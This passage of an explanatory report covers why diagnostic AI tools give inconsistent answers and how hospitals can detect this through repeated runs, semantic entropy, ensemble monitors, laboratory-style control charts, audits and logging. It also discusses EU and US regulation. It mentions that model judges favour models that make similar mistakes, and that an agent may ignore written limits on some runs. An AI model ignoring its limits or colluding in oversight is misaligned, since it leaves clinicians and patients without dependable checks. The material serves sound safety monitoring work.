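Each run needs a new session, since a model may repeat its earlier answer if that answer is still in its context. Somebody has to rephrase or reorder the record to expose a wording-dependent error. For a scattered error, the clinician needs another source, such as a different model, a colleague or a test.

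### Averaging hundreds of answers

An ensemble combines the answers that several runs or models give to the same case. In the "Hot Mess" paper, Hägele and colleagues tested how ensembles change the make-up of a model's errors. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA science question. The model gave a probability for each option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over ensembles of up to 32 answers. At each size, they compared ten ensembles with no answers in common.

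Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in the ensemble, so doubling the number halved the variance, while bias did not change. Statistical theory predicts both results for independent answers. Averaging five of Tool B's answers would reduce its variance from 0.16 to 0.032 and leave its squared bias at 0.04. Its total error would fall from 0.20 to 0.072, and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.44.

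A vote can correct most of Tool B's errors even though averaging leaves its bias unchanged, because a vote rounds the average to a single answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, Tool B averages 0.8 on every case, so rounding usually gives the right answer. On a case where a tool averages 0.4, rounding usually gives the wrong one.

The experiment used exam-style questions and one model, so it does not show how much of a diagnostic tool's error is variance, the only part that repeating the question can reduce.

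### Measuring disagreement

A vote doesn't show how much the runs disagreed, since a diagnosis that wins by three runs to two looks the same as one that wins by five to none. The simplest measure of disagreement is the majority share, the percentage of runs that gave the most common answer.

The majority share ignores how the other runs divide. Suppose three of five runs name a heart attack. The remaining two could both name a dissection, or one could name a dissection and the other a pulmonary embolism. The share is 60% either way. Shannon entropy distinguishes the two:

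entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all the answers given)

Here p is the proportion of runs that gave each answer. Entropy is 0 when every run agrees, 0.97 when the runs split three to two, and 1.37 when they split three, one and one.

Free text creates another problem, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are different words for the same disease. An entropy calculated from the wording would treat them as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that compares meanings instead. It works in four steps:

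1. Ask the model the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Have software test whether each answer implies the other.
3. Put two answers in the same group only if the implication holds in both directions.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

The aim was to detect what the researchers call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant of the protein and sometimes a wrong one. Confabulations are much the same as run-to-run errors.

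Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, life-science questions and mathematical word problems. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy based on wording. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect, so the measure may do better on confabulations alone. The models tested, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old.

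Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the software counted this as a disagreement. The same could happen with "heart attack" and "inferior heart attack", because the second implies the first but not the reverse. That difference might not matter to a physician, but the difference between "stroke" and "stroke caused by bleeding" would matter a great deal, because clot-dissolving drugs would make the bleeding worse.

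For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then asked each question three more times. A hospital could check an AI-written case summary the same way, though this multiplies the number of queries.

Other researchers have since proposed more measures of uncertainty about meaning, including one in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which links confabulation to training that rewards fluent answers over declining to answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That seems premature, because the experiments it relies on tested question-answering, not patient care.

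### Twenty runs on 94 ultrasound cases

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested these signals directly in diagnosis. The study used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with up to five images and a line or two about the patient. Four models answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and gave a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. On the typical case, 59% of the site's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had chosen the right diagnosis.

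The researchers compared majority share and entropy with the models' stated confidence. They also devised a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs in which a model chose an option by its average confidence on those runs. If a model chooses one diagnosis in 14 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 90%, that diagnosis scores 63. If it chooses another in the other six with an average confidence of 70%, that one scores 21. The case's score is the higher of the two, 63.

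Discrimination in the table below is the chance that a case the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Right on first run (of 94) | Right by vote of 20 runs | Discrimination, majority share | Discrimination, combined score | Calibration error, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
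| GPT-5 | 63 | 64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with voting. GPT-4o gained three cases, GPT-5 gained one and Gemini 3 Pro lost two, all within the range of chance. Voting probably made little difference because the runs seldom disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. If the five options were about equally common, two runs of the same model chose the same option roughly 80% of the time.

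After 20 runs, the most common answer was still wrong on 26 cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 50 for GPT-4o. Han and colleagues do not count the cases that a model got wrong on every run, but they suggest that Gemini's wrong answers tended to repeat, which would explain why voting did not help. For GPT-4o, the share of runs that gave the most common answer barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the model must have repeated many of its mistakes almost as consistently as its correct answers.

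Disagreement was more useful for flagging possible errors than for correcting them. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, a low majority share was a reasonable sign of error. Gemini's stated confidence on its first run was almost worthless by comparison, with a discrimination of 0.53. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence stated on the first run did slightly better (0.71) than any measure that needed 20 runs.

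The combined score had the best discrimination for the other three models, and Han and colleagues emphasise that it was the only measure that was statistically significant for all four. But its advantage over the majority share was small, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. For GPT-4o, they are 0.51 to 0.75 for the combined score and 0.46 to 0.69 for the majority share. The researchers also devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

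A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual chance of being right. To measure this, Han and colleagues sorted the cases into ten bands by score and averaged the gap between the score and the percentage correct. GPT-5's combined score was off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 21 for its majority share. Part of this improvement may be automatic. The combined score is nearly always lower than the share because it multiplies the share by a confidence below 100%, and almost any reduction would help an overconfident model.

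### When two models make the same mistake

A second model can expose errors that the first repeats on every run, if the second does not make the same errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40, and comparing their answers reveals the first model's other 160 errors. If the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 120, and the comparison reveals only 80. Errors that two checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

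Simple agreement is a poor measure of this correlation, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

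Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy are both right on 76% of questions and both wrong on 16%, they agree on 92%. Their error consistency, which would be 0 for independent models, is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.75.

This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although seeing both would warn a clinician that at least one is wrong. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement and also accounts for the probability that each model gives to each option. For example, on five-option questions, CAPA is 0.54 if each model puts all its probability on one option and the two choose the same wrong option on half of the questions that both get wrong.

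They applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of general reasoning questions, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern and finds that models with the same developer or underlying architecture share more errors. In one of its datasets, two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, and every pair exceeded that rate.

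Neither study tested diagnosis, and more accurate models still make fewer errors in total. But to estimate how often two leading models will both fail, a hospital would need to run them on its own cases and count the shared mistakes, rather than multiply their error rates. Choosing models from different developers is sensible, though Goel and colleagues found the trend even between developers.

The second model should diagnose the case itself, from the original record, before anyone compares the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's.

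Having a model review its own answer is cheaper but offers less protection. In one of their 12 self-consistency tests, Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether a model would endorse an answer it had supported with incomplete reasoning. The link between self-consistency and repeated clinical mistakes weakened substantially when they left this test out. They compare the behaviour to a common triage failure, in which a model gives broadly right advice but omits a safety warning or a reason to seek urgent care.

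### Combining physicians and models

Physicians and language models learn in different ways, so they may make different mistakes. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 differential diagnoses from physicians and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

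To combine the lists, they first matched different names for the same disease to a standard medical vocabulary. A diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second place, a third of a point for third place, and so on. They weighted each model's points by its past accuracy, gave all physicians a single shared weight, and ranked the diagnoses by total score.

Suppose a physician lists dissection first and heart attack second for the man with chest pain, while a model lists heart attack first and dissection fourth. With equal weights, heart attack scores 1.5 and dissection 1.25, so the combined list still has the wrong disease on top. If a second physician gives the same list as the first, dissection leads by 2.25 to 2.

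Combining all five models put the right diagnosis among the top five more often than any single model did, but put it first only about as often as the best model. Adding even one physician improved every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%.

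The models' leading diagnoses also matched each other more often than they matched the physicians', especially when both answers were wrong. This is good evidence that a physician can add something that another model does not. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and adding a physician helped the best of them least. Zöller and colleagues also caution that the platform chose cases partly for their teaching value, so the gains in ordinary practice would probably be smaller.

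The benefit of combining a physician's list of diagnoses with a model's depends on the physician reaching their own diagnosis independently. If the physician reads the model's list first and adopts its mistake, the combined list counts the same error twice.

Asking several physicians about every patient would be expensive. Zöller and colleagues suggest consulting another expert only when the physician and a group of models disagree, or when the physician is unsure. Suppose two physicians and an AI are each right on 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The first physician and the AI disagree on 320 questions. If the second physician settles those, 104 errors remain, the same as if all three had voted on every question.

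The result is different when the AI is much more accurate. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, a second physician would decide 46 of the 230 disagreements wrongly. With the 10 shared errors, the total would be 56, slightly more than the 50 errors the AI would make alone. When a physician disagrees with a very accurate tool, new evidence is therefore more useful than another opinion on the same record.

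### Flags, delays and repeated mistakes

A hospital that uses disagreement as a warning has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a flag. The table compares three rules on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The mixed tool, described earlier, is always wrong on 10% of cases and sometimes wrong on the rest. When a rule does not flag a case, the clinician accepts the majority answer.

| Rule | Tool B: cases flagged | Tool B: errors not flagged | Mixed tool: cases flagged | Mixed tool: errors not flagged |
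|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs, flag any disagreement | 320 | 40 | 178 | 111 |
| Five runs, flag three-to-two splits | 256 | 7 | 88 | 101 |
| Five runs, flag any disagreement | 672 | Fewer than 1 | 401 | 100 |

For Tool B, flagging every disagreement catches almost every error but sends two-thirds of the cases to the clinician. Flagging only the close splits gives a much better balance between errors caught and cases reviewed. For the mixed tool, the strictest rule flags more than four times as many cases as the close-split rule but catches only one more error. None of the rules would flag any of Tool C's 200 errors.

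Repeated mistakes are dangerous because agreement between runs looks like confidence. When all five runs of the mixed tool agree, the answer is still wrong 17% of the time. A clinician who took agreement as proof would be little safer than if she had run the tool once. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* notes that a low-entropy answer can still offer an invalid explanation.

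Repetition also takes time and money. In Han's study, one GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, and ten took about 16 minutes. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait but cost the same. Twenty runs used about 128,000 tokens per case, compared with 6,300 for one. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results. Ten runs may be practical for a difficult scan, but not for every query in a busy clinic.

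Rerunning an agent's reasoning reuses the original patient interview. If that interview missed the patient's back pain, every rerun will miss it too, and the reruns may agree on a heart attack for that reason. Rerunning also cannot undo a treatment, so it is most useful just before an action that would be hard to reverse, together with a reassessment of the patient.

### What to do when the runs disagree

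The tool can abstain, or withhold a diagnosis, when its answers vary too much. Farquhar and colleagues found that when models declined the questions with the highest semantic entropy, they were more accurate on the rest. In a clinic, abstaining passes the case to someone who may also find it hard, so the tool should still show the competing diagnoses and the findings cited in each run.

The clinician should not treat a narrow majority as an answer. If Tool B's runs split three to two, the majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single run, because the two dissenting runs cancel out two of the three. A four-to-one majority is right 98% of the time. But these figures assume that the tool has the same error rate on every patient, and the clinician cannot know its error rate on a real patient.

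When repeated runs disagree, the clinician should first ask whether the disagreement affects what she would do. If the runs name two viral infections that need the same rest and fluids, she can leave the question open. If they split between a heart attack and an aortic dissection, she needs an urgent scan before she gives anti-clotting drugs, even if four of the five runs named a heart attack.

If no test can settle the question quickly, she should ask a colleague to assess the patient before seeing any of the runs. She should also avoid rerunning the tool until it supports her view. With the probabilities in the chest-pain example, five runs have an 83% chance of naming a dissection at least once and a 41% chance of naming an embolism, so she could find support for almost any suspicion. The number of runs should be fixed in advance, and she should see all of them.

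## Monitoring many cases and limiting the harm of one

A clinician who reruns a tool learns something about one patient, but she treats too few patients to find out how often the tool fails. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000. If she uses it 20 times a week, she will see about one such mistake a year, and she may not recognise it. A hospital where 100 clinicians use the tool that often will have about two a week. Its staff can count the mistakes, compare one month with the next, and notice that a vendor's update has made the answers less consistent, even though nobody could have predicted any single error.

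### How laboratories monitor their instruments

Clinical laboratories have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s. An instrument that measures blood glucose gives slightly different results when it tests the same sample twice, and staff cannot tell from a patient's result how far off it is. They therefore also test control samples, whose values they already know. Imprecision is how widely repeated results spread around their average, and inaccuracy is how far that average lies from the true value. These correspond to variance and bias.

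Staff plot the control results on a Levey-Jennings chart. As *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* illustrates, the chart has time along the bottom and horizontal lines at the average and at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. The points spread further in both directions if the instrument becomes less precise, and move to one side of the average if it drifts.

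Early laboratories set their limits at two standard deviations from the mean. *Internal quality control*, a historical review, reports that about 5% of results fall outside those limits when nothing is wrong. A laboratory that tests 20 controls a day would then have at least one false alarm on 64% of days. James Westgard studied this problem in the 1980s, and laboratories now combine several rules named after him. The table gives the chance that each of three rules raises an alarm, assuming normally distributed results.

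| Rule | Raises an alarm if | Nothing wrong | Standard deviation doubles | Average shifts by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result lies more than three standard deviations from the average | 0.3% | 13% | 16% |
| R-4s | Two results from the same run differ by more than four standard deviations | 0.5% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 4-1s | Four results in a row lie more than one standard deviation from the average, all on the same side | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

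The R-4s rule responds to random error but not to a shift, because a shift moves both results by the same amount. The 4-1s rule responds mainly to shifts, and it flags a failing instrument before the 1-3s rule does in a simulated chart in *Improving quality control for in‐clinic hematology analyzers*.

*Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* sets a target of detecting more than 90% of real problems while rejecting fewer than 5% of sound runs. If the standard deviation doubled, the 1-3s rule alone would need 17 results to reach a 90% chance of detecting the change, so even a large rise in random error can go undetected for a while.

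An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it. *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance* describes a laboratory in Tehran where results broke at least one rule on 4.2% of working days. Staff traced most of these alarms to small changes in pipette volume or room temperature, then recalibrated and tested again. A hospital can't recalibrate a vendor's model, but it can return to an earlier version, restrict the tool or stop using it. Li and Wang (2026) recommend in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that hospitals and manufacturers agree on alert thresholds, corrective action and rollback before they deploy a tool.

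### Running the same cases every week

A past patient whose diagnosis later tests have settled can serve as the equivalent of a control sample. Suppose a hospital assembles a panel of 90 such patients, with one yes-or-no question about each, such as whether the patient has an aortic dissection. Every week, software submits each case five times, each time in a new session with the settings clinicians use, and compares the answers with the known diagnoses. At 71 seconds an answer, the average for GPT-5 in Han's ultrasound study, running all 450 one after another would take about nine hours but almost no staff time.

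At first, the tool has a 10% chance of error on each run of any case. Its error rate could then double in two ways. It could become less consistent, with a 20% chance of error on every case, or it could drift, so that it always gets ten of the 90 cases wrong and still has a 10% chance of error on each of the other 80.

| | Error rate | Squared bias | Variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
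| At first | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Rising inconsistency | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 32% |
| Drift | 20% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 16% |

Disagreement between runs can distinguish rising inconsistency from drift, which the error rate alone cannot do. The hospital would therefore chart both accuracy and disagreement. With 450 runs, the panel's accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points (the square root of 0.09 ÷ 450), so limits of three standard deviations lie at about 86% and 94%. The limits for disagreement lie at about 11% and 25%. Rising inconsistency would cross the limits on both charts, while drift would cross them only on the accuracy chart. Staff should also list the cases whose usual answer has changed, since neither chart identifies them.

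These limits allow only for variation between runs in the same week. Douville, Cembrowski and Strauss (1986), in *The influences of the between- and within-run components of variation*, divide a laboratory test's total variation into two parts:

total standard deviation² = within-run standard deviation² + between-run standard deviation²

For most chemistry and hormone tests, the between-run variation was 0.3 to 3 times as large as the within-run variation. A laboratory "run" is a batch of tests, so it corresponds to a weekly session here. If an AI tool also varies from week to week, limits based on theory would be too narrow and cause false alarms. The hospital should record several ordinary weeks before setting the limits.

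An image classifier that uses no random sampling needs only one run per case. Its chart should be flat, and any change means that somebody has altered the software. With a language model, the hospital could also store two wordings of each case and compare the model's answers, to measure wording-dependent errors separately.

Testing on stored cases can't detect problems that arise before the data reach the tool. Li and Wang describe an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool for thyroid ultrasound, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. A panel of 90 stored cases also can't reveal scattered errors on patients outside the panel.

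Repeating some routine work can partly address the problem of monitoring erratic errors. Laboratories that screen for human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, may retest 0.5–1% of ordinary samples, according to *Quality assurance in human papillomavirus testing for primary cervical screening*. A hospital with 20,000 AI queries a month could rerun 200 of them and track how often the answers differ, even without knowing which are right.

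### How many cases an audit needs

To find out how often the tool is wrong about real patients, clinicians have to review real cases. Suppose they review 300 chosen at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, and when a review finds no errors, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

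The same reasoning gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error at least once:

number of reviews = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

A hospital would need to review 2,995 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, that is about 500 hours of work for what may be a single example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the error rate had doubled to two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 23,500 reviews before the change and as many after it.

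Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only 70% of them, the bound after 300 clean reviews rises to about 1.4%, and the number of reviews needed rises from 2,995 to about 4,300.

Reviewers can use disagreement between runs or models to find the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and the 1,000 cases with the most disagreement contain 80 of them. Reviewing 300 cases at random would uncover about three errors, while reviewing 300 of the high-disagreement cases would uncover about 24. But the error rate in those cases is 8%, compared with 1% overall, so the hospital also needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate and to find errors that every run makes.

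### Five networks that monitor a sixth

Rerunning an image classifier on the same scan produces the same answer, so something else has to read the scan to reveal its errors. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built at Stanford for commercial software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The monitor, called an ensembled monitoring model, consists of five neural networks with different designs, each trained to do the same job as the commercial product. All five read every scan, and the number that agree with the product indicates how far to trust its answer. The hospital can use the monitor without knowing the correct diagnosis or having access to the product's inner workings.

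Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 head CT examinations with a product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

At least one network disagreed with the product on 77% of its 592 errors, so disagreement may help catch scattered errors. But checking every disagreement would mean rereading 45% of all scans, and the product had read two-thirds of those correctly.

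The researchers therefore set stricter thresholds. They flagged a positive answer if no more than two networks agreed with it, and a negative answer only if none did. In a setting where 5% of patients have a bleed, correcting the flagged errors would improve accuracy for positive answers by 38% relative to the product alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For negative answers, the improvement would be only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

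Fang and colleagues conclude that flagging negative answers is worthwhile only where bleeds are common. That conclusion depends on weighting a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look similarly. A missed bleed can kill, so a hospital might accept several extra readings to find one. The gains also depend on radiologists correcting the errors once alerted, and would shrink if they missed some.

The 138 errors that all five networks shared mostly involved very subtle bleeds or features that resemble bleeding, such as calcium deposits. A radiologist can learn to be careful with the lookalikes, but a bleed too faint for the networks may also be too faint for her to notice. Another obstacle is that few hospitals have enough labelled scans to train networks this way. The researchers used up to 18,370 examinations, and the benefit of more data levelled off only after about 10,000.

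A hospital with a monitor could also plot its weekly disagreement rate. A rise might come from the product, a new scanner or a change in the patients, and the fixed panel would help staff work out which.

### When nobody can reproduce the error

After a serious error, hospitals usually reconstruct what happened and look for a cause they can remove. This is difficult when the error does not recur. If a tool misses the dissection in the man with chest pain on 5% of runs, an investigator who resubmits his record ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only correct answers. She might wrongly conclude that the physician misread the screen. If the vendor has updated the model since, she cannot tell whether the update fixed the problem or the original answer was a chance error.

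To separate these explanations, she needs to recreate the original conditions, so the hospital must log at least the following for every case:

- **Input:** the complete text and images, including earlier messages and any documents that the software added.
- **Output:** the full answer and, for an agent, every question, order and result along the way.
- **Version:** the model and the vendor's standing instructions on that date.
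- **Settings:** the temperature and anything else that affects how the model answers.
- **Decisions:** the clinician's diagnosis before she saw the answer, and her final one.

With these records, she can rerun the case many times and change one thing at a time.

| Result of the reruns | Likely form of error |
|---|---|
| Wrong on some runs of the identical input | Run-to-run |
| Wrong every time, but right when someone rewords the record | Wording-dependent |
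| Wrong every time and in any wording, but right on similar patients | Scattered |
| Wrong every time, and on similar patients too | Systematic |
| Right every time | Unclear: too few runs, or a difference that nobody logged |

Li and Wang recommend logging the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. If 40 diagnoses in 1,000 change from wrong to right after the clinician sees the AI's result and 15 change from right to wrong, a log of only the final diagnoses would show neither number. Li and Wang made this recommendation in a narrative review and do not report testing it.

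Even complete logs may not be enough, because vendors retire old models. A hospital could ask for continued access to past versions in its contract. It should also expect some investigations to find no cause that anyone can remove. If the tool made a run-to-run error, the incident is one observation of an error rate, and adding a warning about this kind of patient would do little good. Investigators can still ask why the wrong answer reached the patient. For instance, the physician may have given anti-clotting drugs without a scan, and the hospital can change that step without knowing why the model ranked a heart attack first.

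### Limiting what one wrong answer can cause

Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases, clinicians miss 40 of those errors, and 20 of the missed errors would each lead to a harmful, irreversible treatment. Requiring a confirmatory test that detects 95% of such errors before treatment would reduce the number of patients harmed from 20 to one. The test can catch errors that nobody suspects because it uses new evidence from the patient instead of the record that led to the tool's error.

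The planned treatment should trigger the test, even if nobody doubts the diagnosis. But a CT scan for every suspected heart attack would delay urgent treatment and expose many people to unnecessary radiation. A physician could instead ask every patient about sudden onset and back pain, compare the blood pressure in both arms, and scan only those with a finding that suggests a dissection. This would cause much less delay and radiation exposure, though it will miss some dissections.

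Agents need limits on what they can do alone. In its simulated hospital, MIRA could start medication and request operations. A real hospital might let an agent read records, question the patient and order routine blood tests, but only draft orders for drugs and procedures. It could also cap doses and the number of orders per patient. Separate software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore written instructions on some runs.

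Approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo. A clinician who approves 200 routine blood tests a day will probably stop reading the requests, and may then approve a dangerous drug without reading that request either. Limits on an agent's actions also don't prevent omissions, such as never ordering a needed scan, so some tests have to be compulsory.

Planned follow-up gives the hospital another chance to catch a wrong diagnosis. The hospital can book a telephone call two days after discharge, tell patients which symptoms should bring them back, and look up the final diagnosis weeks later, as the AMIE researchers did. Follow-up must include patients who received no treatment. Suppose a tool labels 900 thyroid lumps harmless and 100 suspicious, and nine of the harmless labels and 30 of the suspicious ones are wrong. If the hospital checks only patients who had surgery for a suspicious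 lump, it will find the 30 false alarms but none of the nine missed cancers. Li and Wang make the same point about monitoring only patients who had surgery.

The right way to limit the harm of an error depends on how fast the disease progresses. A slow-growing thyroid cancer usually leaves time for a second ultrasound months later. An untreated aortic dissection can kill within hours, so the man with chest pain needs protection before he gets the drugs or goes home.

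### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

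These requirements are sensible, but they suit systematic errors better than erratic ones, since a fluent list of diagnoses with the wrong disease ranked first does not look like unexpected performance.

The requirements also do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains.

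EU device law may change further. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on reforming the law, according to *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană. The committee wants to remove AI Act requirements that duplicate device law and to have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with member states. The Commission's original proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

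The AI Act's requirements will help investigators to some extent when they apply. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. But a missed cancer may take longer than that to discover, and the Act does not require a record of the clinician's first diagnosis.

### The FDA's position

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software that makes recommendations to clinicians can qualify if it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they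 do not rely primarily on the software. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown.

That condition helps when an answer conflicts with the evidence on the screen, but not when the tool never collected the evidence.

The January 2026 version of the guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change "a bit confusing" and notes that both the 2022 and 2026 versions say software does not qualify if it gives a specific diagnostic output. The National Law Review (2026) reports that, in practice, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends one diagnosis or treatment. A single answer is quicker to read than a list, but it doesn't show the clinician the alternatives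 that might have made her hesitate.

Manufacturers of AI products that count as devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reporting duties don't apply to software outside the definition of a device. The agency can also approve a plan for a device's future updates in advance, and Li and Wang note that its final guidance on such plans dates from August 2025. How to measure accuracy continuously after sale is less settled. Fang and colleagues describe the FDA's approach to monitoring over a product's whole life as a proposal, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in practice.

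### Whether any rule asks for repeatability

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since 2021, requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. But it sets no minimum, and it does not specify how many times to run a case or how much disagreement is acceptable. It also does not cover a chatbot that its maker does not sell for medical purposes. Article 15 of the AI Act requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, but a tool could satisfy that with the same average score every month while its answers about individual patients kept changing.

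None of the conditions for the US exclusion mentions repeatability, although the FDA can request such data when it reviews a particular device. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. The guidance had advised manufacturers to show that their software's output was precise as well as accurate. A US hospital that wants to know how often a diagnostic tool contradicts itself will therefore usually have to ask the vendor for the figure or run its own panel.
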